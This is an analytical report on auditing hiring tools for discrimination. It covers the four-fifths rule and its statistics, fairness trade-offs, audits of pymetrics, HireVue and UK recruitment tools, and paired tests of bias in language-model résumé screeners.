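US agencies have used the impact ratio since 1978, when they adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces federal law against job discrimination. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the Guidelines gives a calculation in four steps:

1. Divide the number of people selected from each group by the number who applied.
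2. Find the group with the highest selection rate.
3. Divide every other group's selection rate by that rate.
4. Check whether any result is below 0.8, or four-fifths.

In the EEOC's example, an employer hires 48 of 80 White applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants. The selection rates are 60% and 30%, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.5.

Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, according to the official text of the rule (EEOC, 2024), but this isn't a finding of unlawful discrimination. The EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), guidance on applying the same calculation to hiring software, says an employer can still defend the tool by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The employer may still lose if a comparably effective alternative would exclude fewer people from the affected group. *The four-fifths rule is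 not disparate impact* (2022) criticises research on algorithmic fairness for treating the ratio as the whole legal test. The EEOC is preparing to withdraw the Guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but auditors can still use the calculation.

The Guidelines apply the test first to the whole hiring process for a job. If the process shows no adverse impact, the agencies usually don't examine each step. A screen with an impact ratio of 0.5 could go unexamined if the interviewers later hired a larger share of the disadvantaged group. Checking the screen itself requires calculating the ratio from its own passes and rejections.

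### When the numbers are small or large

A low ratio can also arise by chance. The usual check is a two-proportion z-test:

z = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups combined. If both groups had the same chance of passing, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time. In the EEOC's example z is 3.1, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

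In another of the EEOC's examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 White applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The ratio of their selection rates is 0.75, below the threshold, but z is only 0.5. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer White applicant, Black applicants would have had the higher selection rate. The EEOC concludes that these numbers are too small to establish adverse impact without other evidence. Constangy's *Woefully thin statistics doom adverse impact claim* describes a judge who rejected a man's claim that a promotion process disadvantaged men, partly because his sample was too small.

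The four-fifths rule ignores sampling error, as *AgentFairBench* (2026) points out, so it often gives false alarms in small samples. If 100 people from each of two groups apply and every applicant has the same 20% chance of passing, one group's impact ratio will fall below 0.8 about 40% of the time. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* found that the rule also misses many cases of discrimination.

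But a significance test such as the z-test is likely to miss even a large real difference when an employer selects few people. If only ten people from each group apply and the screen passes six from one and three from the other, the rates are again 60% and 30%, but z is only 1.3. The EEOC gives this weakness with small numbers as its reason for preferring a rule of thumb.

With many applicants, a difference can be statistically significant even though the ratio is well above 0.8. If a screen passes 50% of 5,000 people in one group and 47% of 5,000 in the other, the ratio is 0.94 and z is 3.0. Whether such a difference matters depends partly on what the screen does to the people it rejects. The EEOC gives the example of a rule against hiring people with arrest records that disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of White applicants. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, also a ratio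 of 0.94, yet the rule excludes Hispanic applicants two and a half times as often as White applicants.

Even thousands of applicants can be too few if a screen passes only a small number of them. If Screen B passed 125 of 5,000 applicants from one group and 100 of 5,000 from the other, the ratio would be exactly 0.8, but z would be only 1.7.

### How pooling jobs hides a difference

When the numbers are too small, the Guidelines allow evidence from a longer period or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. Combining data from different jobs is riskier.

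| | Group X passed | Group Y passed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.625 |
| Office job | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.625 |
| Both jobs together | 130 of 200 | 130 of 200 | 1.0 |

The screen strongly favours Group X for the warehouse job and Group Y for the office job, but the combined figures show no difference. Bommasani and colleagues compare this to a screen that recommends only men for doctor jobs and only women for nursing jobs. They found that combining the figures hid differences in the pymetrics records too.

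Pooling can also create a difference between groups that exists in neither job. Suppose the screen passes 80% of warehouse applicants and 20% of office applicants, whichever group they belong to. If 80 people from Group X apply for the warehouse job and 20 for the office job, and Group Y does the reverse, the combined selection rates are 68% for Group X and 32% for Group Y. The pooled ratio is 0.47, though the ratio within each job is 1.0.

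The EEOC's procedure therefore starts with each job. A vendor that tests hundreds of jobs separately will get some false alarms. Among 1,000 jobs with no real difference, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 50. Bommasani and colleagues handled this by leaving out jobs where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race and by applying the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged jobs.

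Comparing only broad groups can also hide differences between subgroups. Suppose equal numbers of White women, White men, Black women and Black men apply, and a screen passes 60% of each of the White women and Black men groups and 40% of each of the other two. The pass-rate ratios for race and for sex are both 1.0, but Black women pass only two-thirds as often as White women. The EEOC's older question-and-answer guidance doesn't require employers to compare such subgroups, but its 2023 guidance treats adverse impact on a group defined by a combination of characteristics, such as Asian women, as a possible violation.

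### Why the measures can't all be equal

When groups have different base rates, it is mathematically impossible for a screen to satisfy every definition of fairness. A vendor might use this to defend unequal error rates, but it doesn't justify every difference.

The argument became prominent through COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as White people. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, making high-risk ratings equally likely to be right for both leads to different error rates among people who do not reoffend. In the COMPAS data, 51%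 of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended.

In hiring terms, with *b* for the base rate, her equation is

share of unqualified applicants passed = *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

If two groups have the same precision and recall but different base rates, the share of unqualified applicants who pass must differ. The table shows an example with 1,000 applicants in each group.

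| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 400 | 200 |
| Qualified, passed | 320 | 160 |
| Unqualified, passed | 80 | 40 |
| **Miss rate** | 20% | 20% |
| **Precision** | 80% | 80% |
| **Share of unqualified passed** | 13% | 5% |
| **Selection rate** | 40% | 20% |

To give unqualified people in Group Y the same 13% chance of passing, the screen would have to pass about 107 of them, which would lower its precision for that group to 60%. To give Group Y a selection rate of 40%, the screen would have to pass 400 of the group's members, at least 200 of whom would be unqualified.

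*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. It considers three conditions: people with the same score should be equally likely to be qualified whatever their group, qualified people should have the same average score in each group, and so should unqualified people. All three can hold only if each group has the same share of qualified people or the scores predict perfectly. The result also applies to human decision-makers, so an employer can't avoid it by returning to recruiters.

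Neither result justifies a gap in miss rates. In the table above, the two groups have equal miss rates and equal precision, and differ in how often unqualified people get through. In a criminal court, a false positive can mean a harsher sentence, and Chouldechova would sometimes let precision differ there to equalise both kinds of error. In hiring, a false positive usually means an extra interview for the employer. The results also can't be used to defend Screen B, because its two groups have the same base rate of 2%.

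Equalising miss rates may be difficult. Hardt and colleagues propose choosing a separate cut-off for each group, but the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment-related tests. An employer would usually have to find out why the screen misjudges qualified people in one group and fix the cause instead, for example by replacing a parser that can't read foreign qualifications.

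### When the base rates come from biased labels

The base rates in these examples are true by definition, but a real employer has to estimate them from labels. Suppose the labels for Screen B come from recruiters who overlook the same 50 qualified people as the screen. The recruiters would record 90 qualified people in Group X and 60 in Group Y, giving base rates of 1.8% and 1.2%, although the true rate is 2% in both.

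By those labels, Screen B's miss rate is zero in both groups, and its impact ratio is 1.0. It would pass both tests, although it rejects 40% of the qualified people in Group Y. Group Y's lower recorded base rate might even lead the employer to think that the group should be selected at a lower rate.

Chouldechova warns of the same problem in her own data, which record only reoffending that came to official attention. US police solved just 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. If one group's offenders are more likely to be caught, a fairness test could give a misleading result. In hiring, an employer can reduce the problem by having reviewers judge applications without names or by giving a sample of rejected applicants a work test, though a badly chosen test could introduce its own bias.

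### The case for each test

The impact ratio's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of who is qualified. If an employer demands a degree for work that people without one do well, it will label applicants without degrees unqualified, so they won't count towards the miss rate. A low impact ratio could still show that the requirement excludes one group more than another. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates a suitable aim in employment, where law or policy may call for them.

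Critics object that selection rates shouldn't be equal if qualifications differ. Hardt and colleagues point out that requiring equal rates would rule out even a perfect screen whenever the groups have different shares of qualified applicants, and would allow an employer to pass qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another. Trying to narrow the gap in selection rates can also make a screen less accurate. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) reports that this change to the training data helped slightly but reduced accuracy.

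The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) has raised a further objection, concluding that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. According to OPM, the federal personnel office, the objection is that liability for unequal outcomes encourages employers to make decisions based on race.

However, the Guidelines don't require equal selection rates. If a procedure has an adverse impact, they ask the employer to show that it is valid, so an employer with good evidence can keep a screen whose ratio is below 0.8. The critics' concern is more persuasive when that evidence is expensive to produce, because an employer might find it cheaper to adjust its selection rates.

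The miss-rate gap avoids much of this dispute. It directly measures the harm to qualified people, and a perfect screen always passes. Hardt and colleagues add that it gives the employer a reason to collect better information about groups its software assesses poorly. But it is only as reliable as the labels, and it costs far more to measure. An employer can reasonably calculate impact ratios for every job and audit rejected applications by group where a ratio is low, as long as it also audits some jobs where the ratio looks fine, to catch screens like Screen B.

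### Age, disability and missing records

Both tests require the employer to know each applicant's group. The Guidelines call for records by sex, race and ethnic group, but they don't cover age or disability, which fall under separate laws. Employers therefore often lack the data they need to run either test for older or disabled applicants.

Even race and sex are often missing from applicant data. In the pymetrics data, about 60% of applicants had no recorded race and 52% had no recorded gender. The published summary of applicants has no figures for age or disability. Bommasani and colleagues think these gaps made them undercount adverse impact, partly because they had to leave out positions where too few applicants reported their race.

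Missing answers can also distort the ratio of selection rates. Suppose 40% of applicants in each of two groups state their group, and the screen passes half of those applicants from each group. The measured ratio is 1.0. If the screen passes half of the remaining applicants in one group but 30% in the other, the true selection rates are 50% and 38%, a ratio of 0.76.

The records needed for these tests may become scarcer in the US. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes a plan to end the duty to keep records that allow analysis of selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. The EEOC (2026) has separately proposed ending the reports in which larger employers break down their workforce by race and sex. That proposal matters less here because the reports count employees rather than applicants, so they don't show whom a screen rejected.

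Employers can ask applicants for their age group and any disability on a voluntary form and keep the answers away from recruiters and the screen. Graduation dates are a rough substitute for age, though they will misclassify people who studied late.

A single impact ratio for disability may show very little, even with complete records, because disabilities differ so much. Suppose 200 disabled people apply, ten of whom have a speech impairment, and a video screen rejects all ten. If it passes half of the other 190 and half of the applicants without disabilities, the selection rates are 47.5% for disabled applicants and 50% for the rest. The impact ratio is 0.95, and because only ten people are affected, no routine statistical test of disabled applicants as a whole would detect the problem.

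An employer can look for this kind of failure by examining what the screen measures. It can ask people with different impairments to try the assessment, and check whom each rule removes. For example, even without knowing which applicants are disabled, it can review the applications that a filter on employment gaps removed, some of which may come from people who were in medical treatment.

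## What audits of hiring tools in use have found

Calculating these ratios for a screen already in use requires the screen's records, which vendors rarely share. Pymetrics, however, gave Bommasani and colleagues data on 3,372,132 people who applied for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. About half of the employers had annual revenues above $5 billion.

Under the contract, pymetrics could read the paper 30 days before publication and ask the researchers to remove confidential information, but it couldn't change or block the findings. The funders included the US National Science Foundation, according to Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026).

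### Results for each position

Across all positions combined, the classifiers recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 52.5 / 58.3, or 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule.

The researchers then tested each position separately, since pooling positions can hide differences. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. In the main results, they also corrected for the number of positions tested.

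| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Adverse impact before correction | 136 | 75 | 46 | 17 |
| Adverse impact after correction | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) | 6 (0.80%) | 4 (0.46%) |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% | 1.56% | 0.82% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% | 2.03% | 1.09% |
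| Shortfall in recommendations | 11,513 | 29,320 | 647 | 1,519 |

The 10.62% and 5.32% are shares of the positions that had enough data, not of all 1,746. Nobody knows how the remaining positions would have scored.

The shortfall is how many more recommendations a group would have received in the affected positions if the classifiers had recommended its members as often as those of the most recommended group. For example, if a job has 1,000 Black applicants and the classifier recommends 45% of them and 60% of White applicants, the most recommended group, the shortfall is 150.

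Dividing each shortfall by the number of applications gives the average gap in recommendation rates. Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to the 82 positions, so their recommendation rate there was about 29 percentage points below that of the most recommended group. For Asian applicants, the gap was about 25 points. With gaps this large, most of these applications probably went to positions that missed the four-fifths threshold by a wide margin.

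Stanford HAI's and Stanford University's press summaries of the study mix up two rows of the table. They say that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants applied to such positions, but those figures are shares of applications. The shares of applicants are 31% and 19%. The study also can't support Stanford HAI's claim that the tools "increase racial bias", because it didn't compare pymetrics with another way of screening the same people.

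The results varied by occupation. After correction, 8 of the 48 computing and mathematical positions tested had adverse impact on Black applicants, compared with 2 of 64 sales positions. In architecture and engineering, even the combined ratios were below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, but those figures come from only eight and ten positions, respectively.

Adverse impact by sex was much rarer, affecting women in 17 positions and men in one. When the researchers grouped applicants by both race and sex, 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact on their group, compared with 26% for Black applicants as a whole. Part of the increase may come from the method, because the highest selection rate among eight groups tends to be higher than the highest among four, which lowers the other groups' ratios.

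### Unequal rejection and wrongful rejection

These figures show that the classifiers rejected some groups more often than others, but not whether they rejected qualified people from those groups more often, because the records don't identify who was qualified. In the example above, anywhere from none to all of the 150 missing recommendations could have gone to qualified people.

The shortfall of 11,513 is therefore not an estimate of wrongful rejections. The true number could be lower, but it could also be much higher, because the shortfall leaves out qualified people whom the classifiers rejected in positions where the groups had similar rates.

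The study's coverage is also limited, since most applicants did not report their race. Only 16% of all applicants gave the United States as their country, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London. US law may not apply to many of the positions, so the four-fifths rule is best treated here as a common benchmark. If an employer recruited for one position in several countries, differences between countries could also partly explain a gap between racial groups.

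Bommasani and colleagues used a cut-off score of 0.5 throughout, as pymetrics recommended, but some clients divided the recommended applicants into "recommend" and "highly recommend", and others sorted all applicants into five tiers. An employer that interviewed only the top tier applied a stricter cut-off, so its impact ratios could have been quite different from those in the audit.

The last applications in the data are from December 2022, and every score came from games. The results are strong evidence about pymetrics in those years, but they provide little evidence about a language model that reads résumés in 2026.

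### How the classifiers passed earlier tests

Pymetrics researchers had earlier reported no difference large enough to prompt legal scrutiny. Across 52 models, the impact ratio for Black applicants relative to White applicants averaged 0.93. But the standard deviation was 0.10, so if the ratios followed a bell curve, roughly one model in ten was below 0.8. That spread is broadly in line with what the later study found.

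The company also tested every model before releasing it. It ran each model on people who had played the games and stated their sex and race, and it retrained the model if the ratio was too low. If no version passed, the company did not release the model.

In their 2020 audit, Wilson and colleagues confirmed that the code did this correctly and that the models didn't use demographic data as an input. They also tried to get a biased model past the test, for example by supplying invented data in which White men were heavily over-represented among the client's employees. The code either produced a model that met the four-fifths rule or produced none.

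The auditors found one possible weakness in how pymetrics handled missing data. Black players were more likely to have missing game results, which pymetrics replaced with the median for all players. The auditors compared this with six other ways of filling in missing results and found that the choice of method did not substantially affect whether the model passed.

Nothing in the software stopped an employee from releasing an untested model. To prevent this, pymetrics required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, and the auditors considered these safeguards reasonable.

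A model can pass this test and still have adverse impact in use, because the applicants for a particular job differ from the people in the test data. Suppose a model passes 70% of cautious players and 40% of bold ones. In the test data, half of Group X and half of Group Y play cautiously, so the model passes 55% of each group and the impact ratio is 1.0. Among the applicants, 80% of Group X but only 30% of Group Y play cautiously, so the model passes 64% of Group X and 49% of Group Y, and the impact ratio is 0.77.

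Retraining a model until it passes could make this worse, because some models will pass partly by happening to suit the people in the test data. A cut-off chosen after the results are known looks better than it is for a similar reason.

Pymetrics also had a process for retesting its models every year after release, which might have caught such cases, but Wilson and colleagues didn't audit it. Their audit and the later study are compatible, because the audit found that the company ran its pre-release test as it said it did, and the later study found that the test didn't reliably predict what would happen to applicants.

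Nobody has established why the differences arose. Sarah Bana, one of the study's authors, told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that she guesses behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people inflate balloons that can pop, and someone who has experienced poverty may reasonably take fewer risks. She also suspects that training on a client's current employees contributes to the differences if few of them come from minority groups.

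The audit data partly support her first guess. Depending on the statistical test, 18 to 33% of the comparisons between racial groups on the game measures showed a significant difference. But differences between men and women were more common, at 30 to 47%, even though the later study found little adverse impact by sex. Groups can evidently play the games differently without adverse impact resulting.

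Pymetrics has not disputed the findings in coverage of the study. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Marketplace could not reach pymetrics before publishing *AI hiring tools can be biased, new study finds*.

### Rejection from every position

Because the records follow each applicant across employers, Bommasani and colleagues could also measure *systemic rejection*, which occurs when the same person is rejected from every position she applies for. Some people will have this experience by bad luck alone. To allow for luck, the researchers calculated how often it would happen if each position's decision were independent of the others. For one applicant, this is the product of the rejection rates:

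chance of rejection everywhere = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₖ

Here *r*₁ is the first position's rejection rate, and so on for all *k* positions. Someone who applies for three positions with rejection rates of 40%, 50% and 60% has a 12% chance of being rejected for all three. The baseline is the average of these chances over all applicants.

The observed rate of rejection from every position was higher than the baseline for every number of applications. Of the 35,712 people who applied for four positions, 10% were rejected from all four. Of the 522 who applied for ten, 4% were rejected from all ten. If every position rejected half its applicants and the decisions were independent, these rates would be about 6% and 0.1%.

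The figure for ten positions represents only about 21 people, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 6%. That is still far above the rate expected by luck, which is less than one person in 522. About 84% of applicants applied for only one pymetrics position, so the study can't show whether they would have had the same results elsewhere.

One reason for the repeated rejections is that pymetrics reused stored game results for up to 330 days. If an applicant played badly because she was ill or distracted, every other client she applied to in that time judged her on the same results. In rare cases, two employers used the same model and so gave her an identical score; the researchers found 42 models shared between companies. More often, different models gave similar weight to the same stored results.

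Repeated rejection can be correct, though. Suppose half of all applicants could do any of four jobs and the other half could do none of them. Four perfect screens from unrelated vendors would reject the same half from all four jobs, while the independence formula predicts that only 6% would be rejected from all four. An observed rate above that baseline can therefore result from consistently correct decisions as well as consistently wrong ones.

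To find out what happens without a shared vendor, the researchers used an experiment in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021. The assumption that companies decide independently predicted the results well. Among fictitious applicants with four applications, 28.9% heard back from no employer, compared with a predicted 33.3%. Among those with ten, 3.2% heard back from none, compared with a predicted 6.4%. The overall difference was not statistically significant.

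This comparison has two weaknesses. Kline and his colleagues designed the résumés to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree on whom to reject. Real applicants vary in ability, so even employers with entirely separate screens would often reject the same people. The experiment also generally used each exact résumé for only one position, so Bommasani and colleagues had to treat résumés as one person's if they shared a name and other details such as race, age group and club memberships. A better comparison would follow real people who apply to employers with different vendors.

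The study does establish that the outcomes were correlated, which makes any wrongful rejection more harmful. Suppose four screens each reject 25% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, about 0.4% of qualified people who apply to all four are rejected every time. If all four screens make the same mistakes, 25% are rejected every time. Each screen's miss rate is 25% in both cases, so even accurate miss rates from every employer wouldn't show whether the same people were being rejected everywhere.

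### Whether applying more widely would help

Software can rescore an old application for a different job, so the researchers could examine what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. They picked 1,000 applicants at random and had pymetrics run them through 495 of its models, which produced results for 939 people. No one failed every model, and the fewest recommendations anyone received was 52.

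Nobody applies for every job, so a second simulation was more realistic. It linked two models if both had scored the same real applicant, assuming that such jobs attract similar people. This gave each applicant a set of 145 models on average, including those that had actually scored her. The researchers then drew models at random from her set and counted how many she needed.

The share of people rejected by every model fell below 0.1% only when there were 25 models. Ten would have been enough if the models' decisions had been independent. In the real data, only 19 people applied for 20 or more pymetrics positions in four years, although they presumably also applied to employers that didn't use pymetrics. Even a recommendation wouldn't guarantee an interview.

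### Who paid for the audits and what they covered

Two other audits of hiring software are often cited. In 2020, HireVue, which sells video interviews and assessments, had the consultancy O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) audit some of them. ORCAA's report is *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020). The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, audited several makers of recruitment tools between August 2023 and May 2024.

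| Audit | Who paid | What the auditors examined | What they did not test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | Pymetrics, through a university grant | Source code, records of seven client projects and the data from one | Link to job performance, combined groups such as Black women, yearly retests |
| ORCAA | Presumably HireVue, as the client | Ready-made assessments for early-career and campus hires | HireVue's other assessments |
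| ICO (2024) | The regulator | Compliance with data protection law | Tools that use biometric data or generative AI |
| Bommasani and colleagues | Public and university funders | Scores and outcomes of about 4.2 million applications | Who was qualified, what employers did with the results |

Pymetrics paid for the audit of its own tool, which created an obvious conflict of interest. Wilson and colleagues tried to limit it by taking full payment before they delivered their findings, publishing the contract and budget, and keeping their methods secret from the company during the work. Pymetrics still had some influence. It set the four-fifths rule as the standard, chose which client projects the auditors saw, and had the description of its training process removed from the public report. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues), the peer-reviewed version, has eight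 authors, four of whom worked at pymetrics.

The HireVue audit supports a narrower claim than its best-known sentence suggests. HireVue's *Industry leadership* quotes ORCAA's conclusion that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". According to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, the audit looked at one representative use and was not comprehensive. The conclusion is also about fairness and doesn't support a claim about accuracy. ORCAA's method has an advantage over a code audit because it includes consulting people inside and outside the company about how a tool could fail them.

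Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) reports that about 20% of HireVue's customers used its predictive feature for automated scoring, while the rest had people review the videos. HireVue (2021) published a separate audit of the industrial psychology behind its assessments, which included evidence on fairness and test bias.

The UK audits covered more companies and were run by a regulator, but the companies took part voluntarily, so those with the most to hide may have declined. Hunton's *UK ICO publishes report on audit of AI recruitment tools* reports that the auditors made 296 recommendations, and the ICO says the companies accepted all of them at least in part. Many concerned privacy, such as the collection of unnecessary personal data. The number of recommendations doesn't show how many applicants any tool wrongly rejected. Inside Privacy's *ICO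 audit on AI recruitment tools* notes that the audits excluded generative AI, so they left out the newest kind of screen.

Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examined early audits of hiring systems and the incentives behind them, and concluded that audits alone won't make vendors accountable. The pymetrics case supports this. Bana told Smith that she had expected the company's algorithms to be an example of best practice, and that buyers tend to take an audit at face value. A buyer who knew only that pymetrics had passed an audit in 2020 would have had no reason to check the results for the positions she was filling.

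### What the audits found about accuracy

A&O Shearman's *UK ICO makes recommendations on AI in recruitment* reports that many companies in the UK audits monitored their tools for accuracy and bias and corrected problems, but some had not tested accuracy adequately or at all. An accuracy percentage from one of those companies would have little evidence to support it.

The audit of pymetrics by Wilson and colleagues includes a full set of figures, which is rarer, for a model that the company's data scientists had chosen for a client. The model had an accuracy of 72%, a precision of 62% and a recall of 75%. These figures imply that about 40% of the people in the test data were the client's employees and the rest were other people who had played the company's games. A model that rejected everyone would therefore have been about 60% accurate, so this one made roughly 12 more correct decisions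 per 100 people.

A recall of 75% means that the model missed a quarter of the client's own employees in the test, whom pymetrics was using as examples of what the client wanted. Some of the other players it passed might also have done the job well, so the true precision could be higher than 62%. Although the figures come from one model in 2020 and measure resemblance to employees rather than ability, they are far below "almost 100% accurate".

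## What paired tests of language-model screeners have found

The pymetrics records couldn't show whether differences in recommendation rates between groups were due to differences between the applicants. A *paired test* rules out that explanation by submitting matched applications that differ only in a cue such as a name. Economists developed the method to test human recruiters, and researchers now use it on language models.

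### From employers to models

In the best-known paired test, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés under distinctively White or Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that résumés with White names received 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points over the 6.5% rate for Black names. The later experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters found a gap of 1.6 points.

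Gao and colleagues used the same design on language models. For each job posting, they invented two candidates with the same education, work history, age and sex but different names. In a separate request for each candidate, they told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Only the pairs with different answers affect the result:

gap = (pairs where only the White-named candidate passes − pairs where only the Black-named candidate passes) / all pairs

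Across 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, passed only the White-named candidate in 953 and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The pass rate for White-named candidates was therefore higher by 510 / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

A screen can have a small gap and still be inaccurate. Screen A, the invented screen that rejects everyone, would show no gap on a paired test because it rejects both candidates in every pair.

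A paired test can disprove a claim of near-perfect accuracy, though not confirm one, because it puts an upper limit on a screen's accuracy. Matched candidates are either both qualified or both unqualified, so a screen that passes one and rejects the other must be wrong about one of them. GPT-3.5 did this in 1,396 pairs, so at least 1,396 of its 48,048 decisions were wrong, and its accuracy on these candidates was at most 97.1%.

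### The early results

In 2024 the Bloomberg journalists Leon Yin, Davey Alba and Leonardo Nicoletti had GPT-3.5 rank equally qualified résumés 1,000 times. FlowingData's *Racial bias in OpenAI GPT resume rankings* (2024) quotes their conclusion that the model favoured some groups' names enough to fail benchmarks for job discrimination. The Business of Fashion reports that names distinctive to Black Americans were the least likely to be ranked first for a financial analyst job. The pattern changed with the job, and ZDNET reports that for a human resources role the model ranked Hispanic women's names first nearly twice as often as each set of men's names.

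Lerner argues in *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis* that ChatGPT isn't racist but is bad at recruiting. Bloomberg's test couldn't settle whether it is bad at recruiting, because the résumés were all equally good.

The most quoted figure from this period comes from Wilson and Caliskan (2024), *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. (This is not the Wilson who audited pymetrics.) Wilson and Caliskan put Black and White men's and women's names on 554 résumés and used semantic matching to compare them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They then checked whether each group appeared equally often among the 10% of résumés most similar to each job description.

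Combining three models with nine occupations gave 27 tests for racial differences. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%, with no significant difference in the rest. The 85.1% is a share of model-and-occupation combinations, about 23 of 27, and it includes every statistically significant difference in favour of White names, however small. The other percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 27, so the published shares may pool several cut-offs.

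The University of Washington says the models favoured White-associated names "85% of the time", and *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) cites the figure as 85% of comparisons. The figure is easy to misread because it does not measure how much a name would lower an applicant's chances.

The direction also depended on which names the researchers chose. In the main test, the White names were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names, to reflect the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan used equally common names, Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The models may have been responding partly to how familiar a name was. This makes it harder to isolate the effect of race, but a model that favors common names would still disadvantage applicants with rare ones, and the Black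 names are rarer in the US population.

In the main experiment, men's names did better than women's in 51.9% of tests and worse in 11.1%. White men's names did better than Black men's in all 27 tests.

### Fourteen models, 2023 to 2026

Gao and colleagues ran their test on 14 models, using about 6,000 real US postings for entry-level jobs and four pairs of candidates for each. The table shows which group each of ten models favoured and by how many percentage points. "None" means the gap was not statistically significant.

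| Model | Race gap | Sex gap | Race pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | White, 2.12 | Men, 1.92 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | None | Women, 5.80 | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Black, 0.61 | Women, 1.85 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Black, 3.01 | Women, 0.84 | 15.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Black, 0.70 | Women, 0.41 | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Black, 1.04 | Women, 2.12 | 9.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | None | Women, 0.68 | 11.7% |
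| GPT-5.4-mini | None | None | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Black, 0.67 | Women, 0.18 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | Black, 1.60 | Women, 0.67 | 5.9% |

GPT-3.5 was the only model that favoured White-coded names. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine favoured Black-coded names and four showed no significant gap. Two of those nine gaps are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. In the sex test, which covered 12 of these newer models, ten favoured women and two showed no significant gap.

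This is good evidence that newer models don't share GPT-3.5's preference, at least in this test, but weaker evidence of a change between generations, because GPT-3.5 is the only model from 2023.

Gaps in percentage points can mislead when pass rates differ. GPT-3.5's gap is larger than the 1.6 points Kline and his colleagues found among employers, but it passed 91% of all candidates, so its impact ratio for Black-coded names was about 0.98. The ratio was about 0.67 in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. Only Claude 3 Haiku's gap in the sex test is large enough to fail the four-fifths rule. The model passed roughly 22% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of 0.79.

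The gap in pass rates can also be near zero even when changing the name changes many decisions. In the race test, GPT-oss-120b passed about 13% of candidates, or about 3,100 in each group. It passed only the White-named candidate in 1,382 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 1,421. These differences nearly cancel out, but about 45% of the candidates who passed under one name failed under the other.

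Some of those reversals may be random, since a model can give different answers to the same request. Sending each profile twice under the same name would show how many. The models also had little information about each job, since they saw the company, job title, location and date but no job description. GPT-oss-120b's results need extra caution because it passed 45% of candidates in the sex test, a jump with no obvious explanation in the design.

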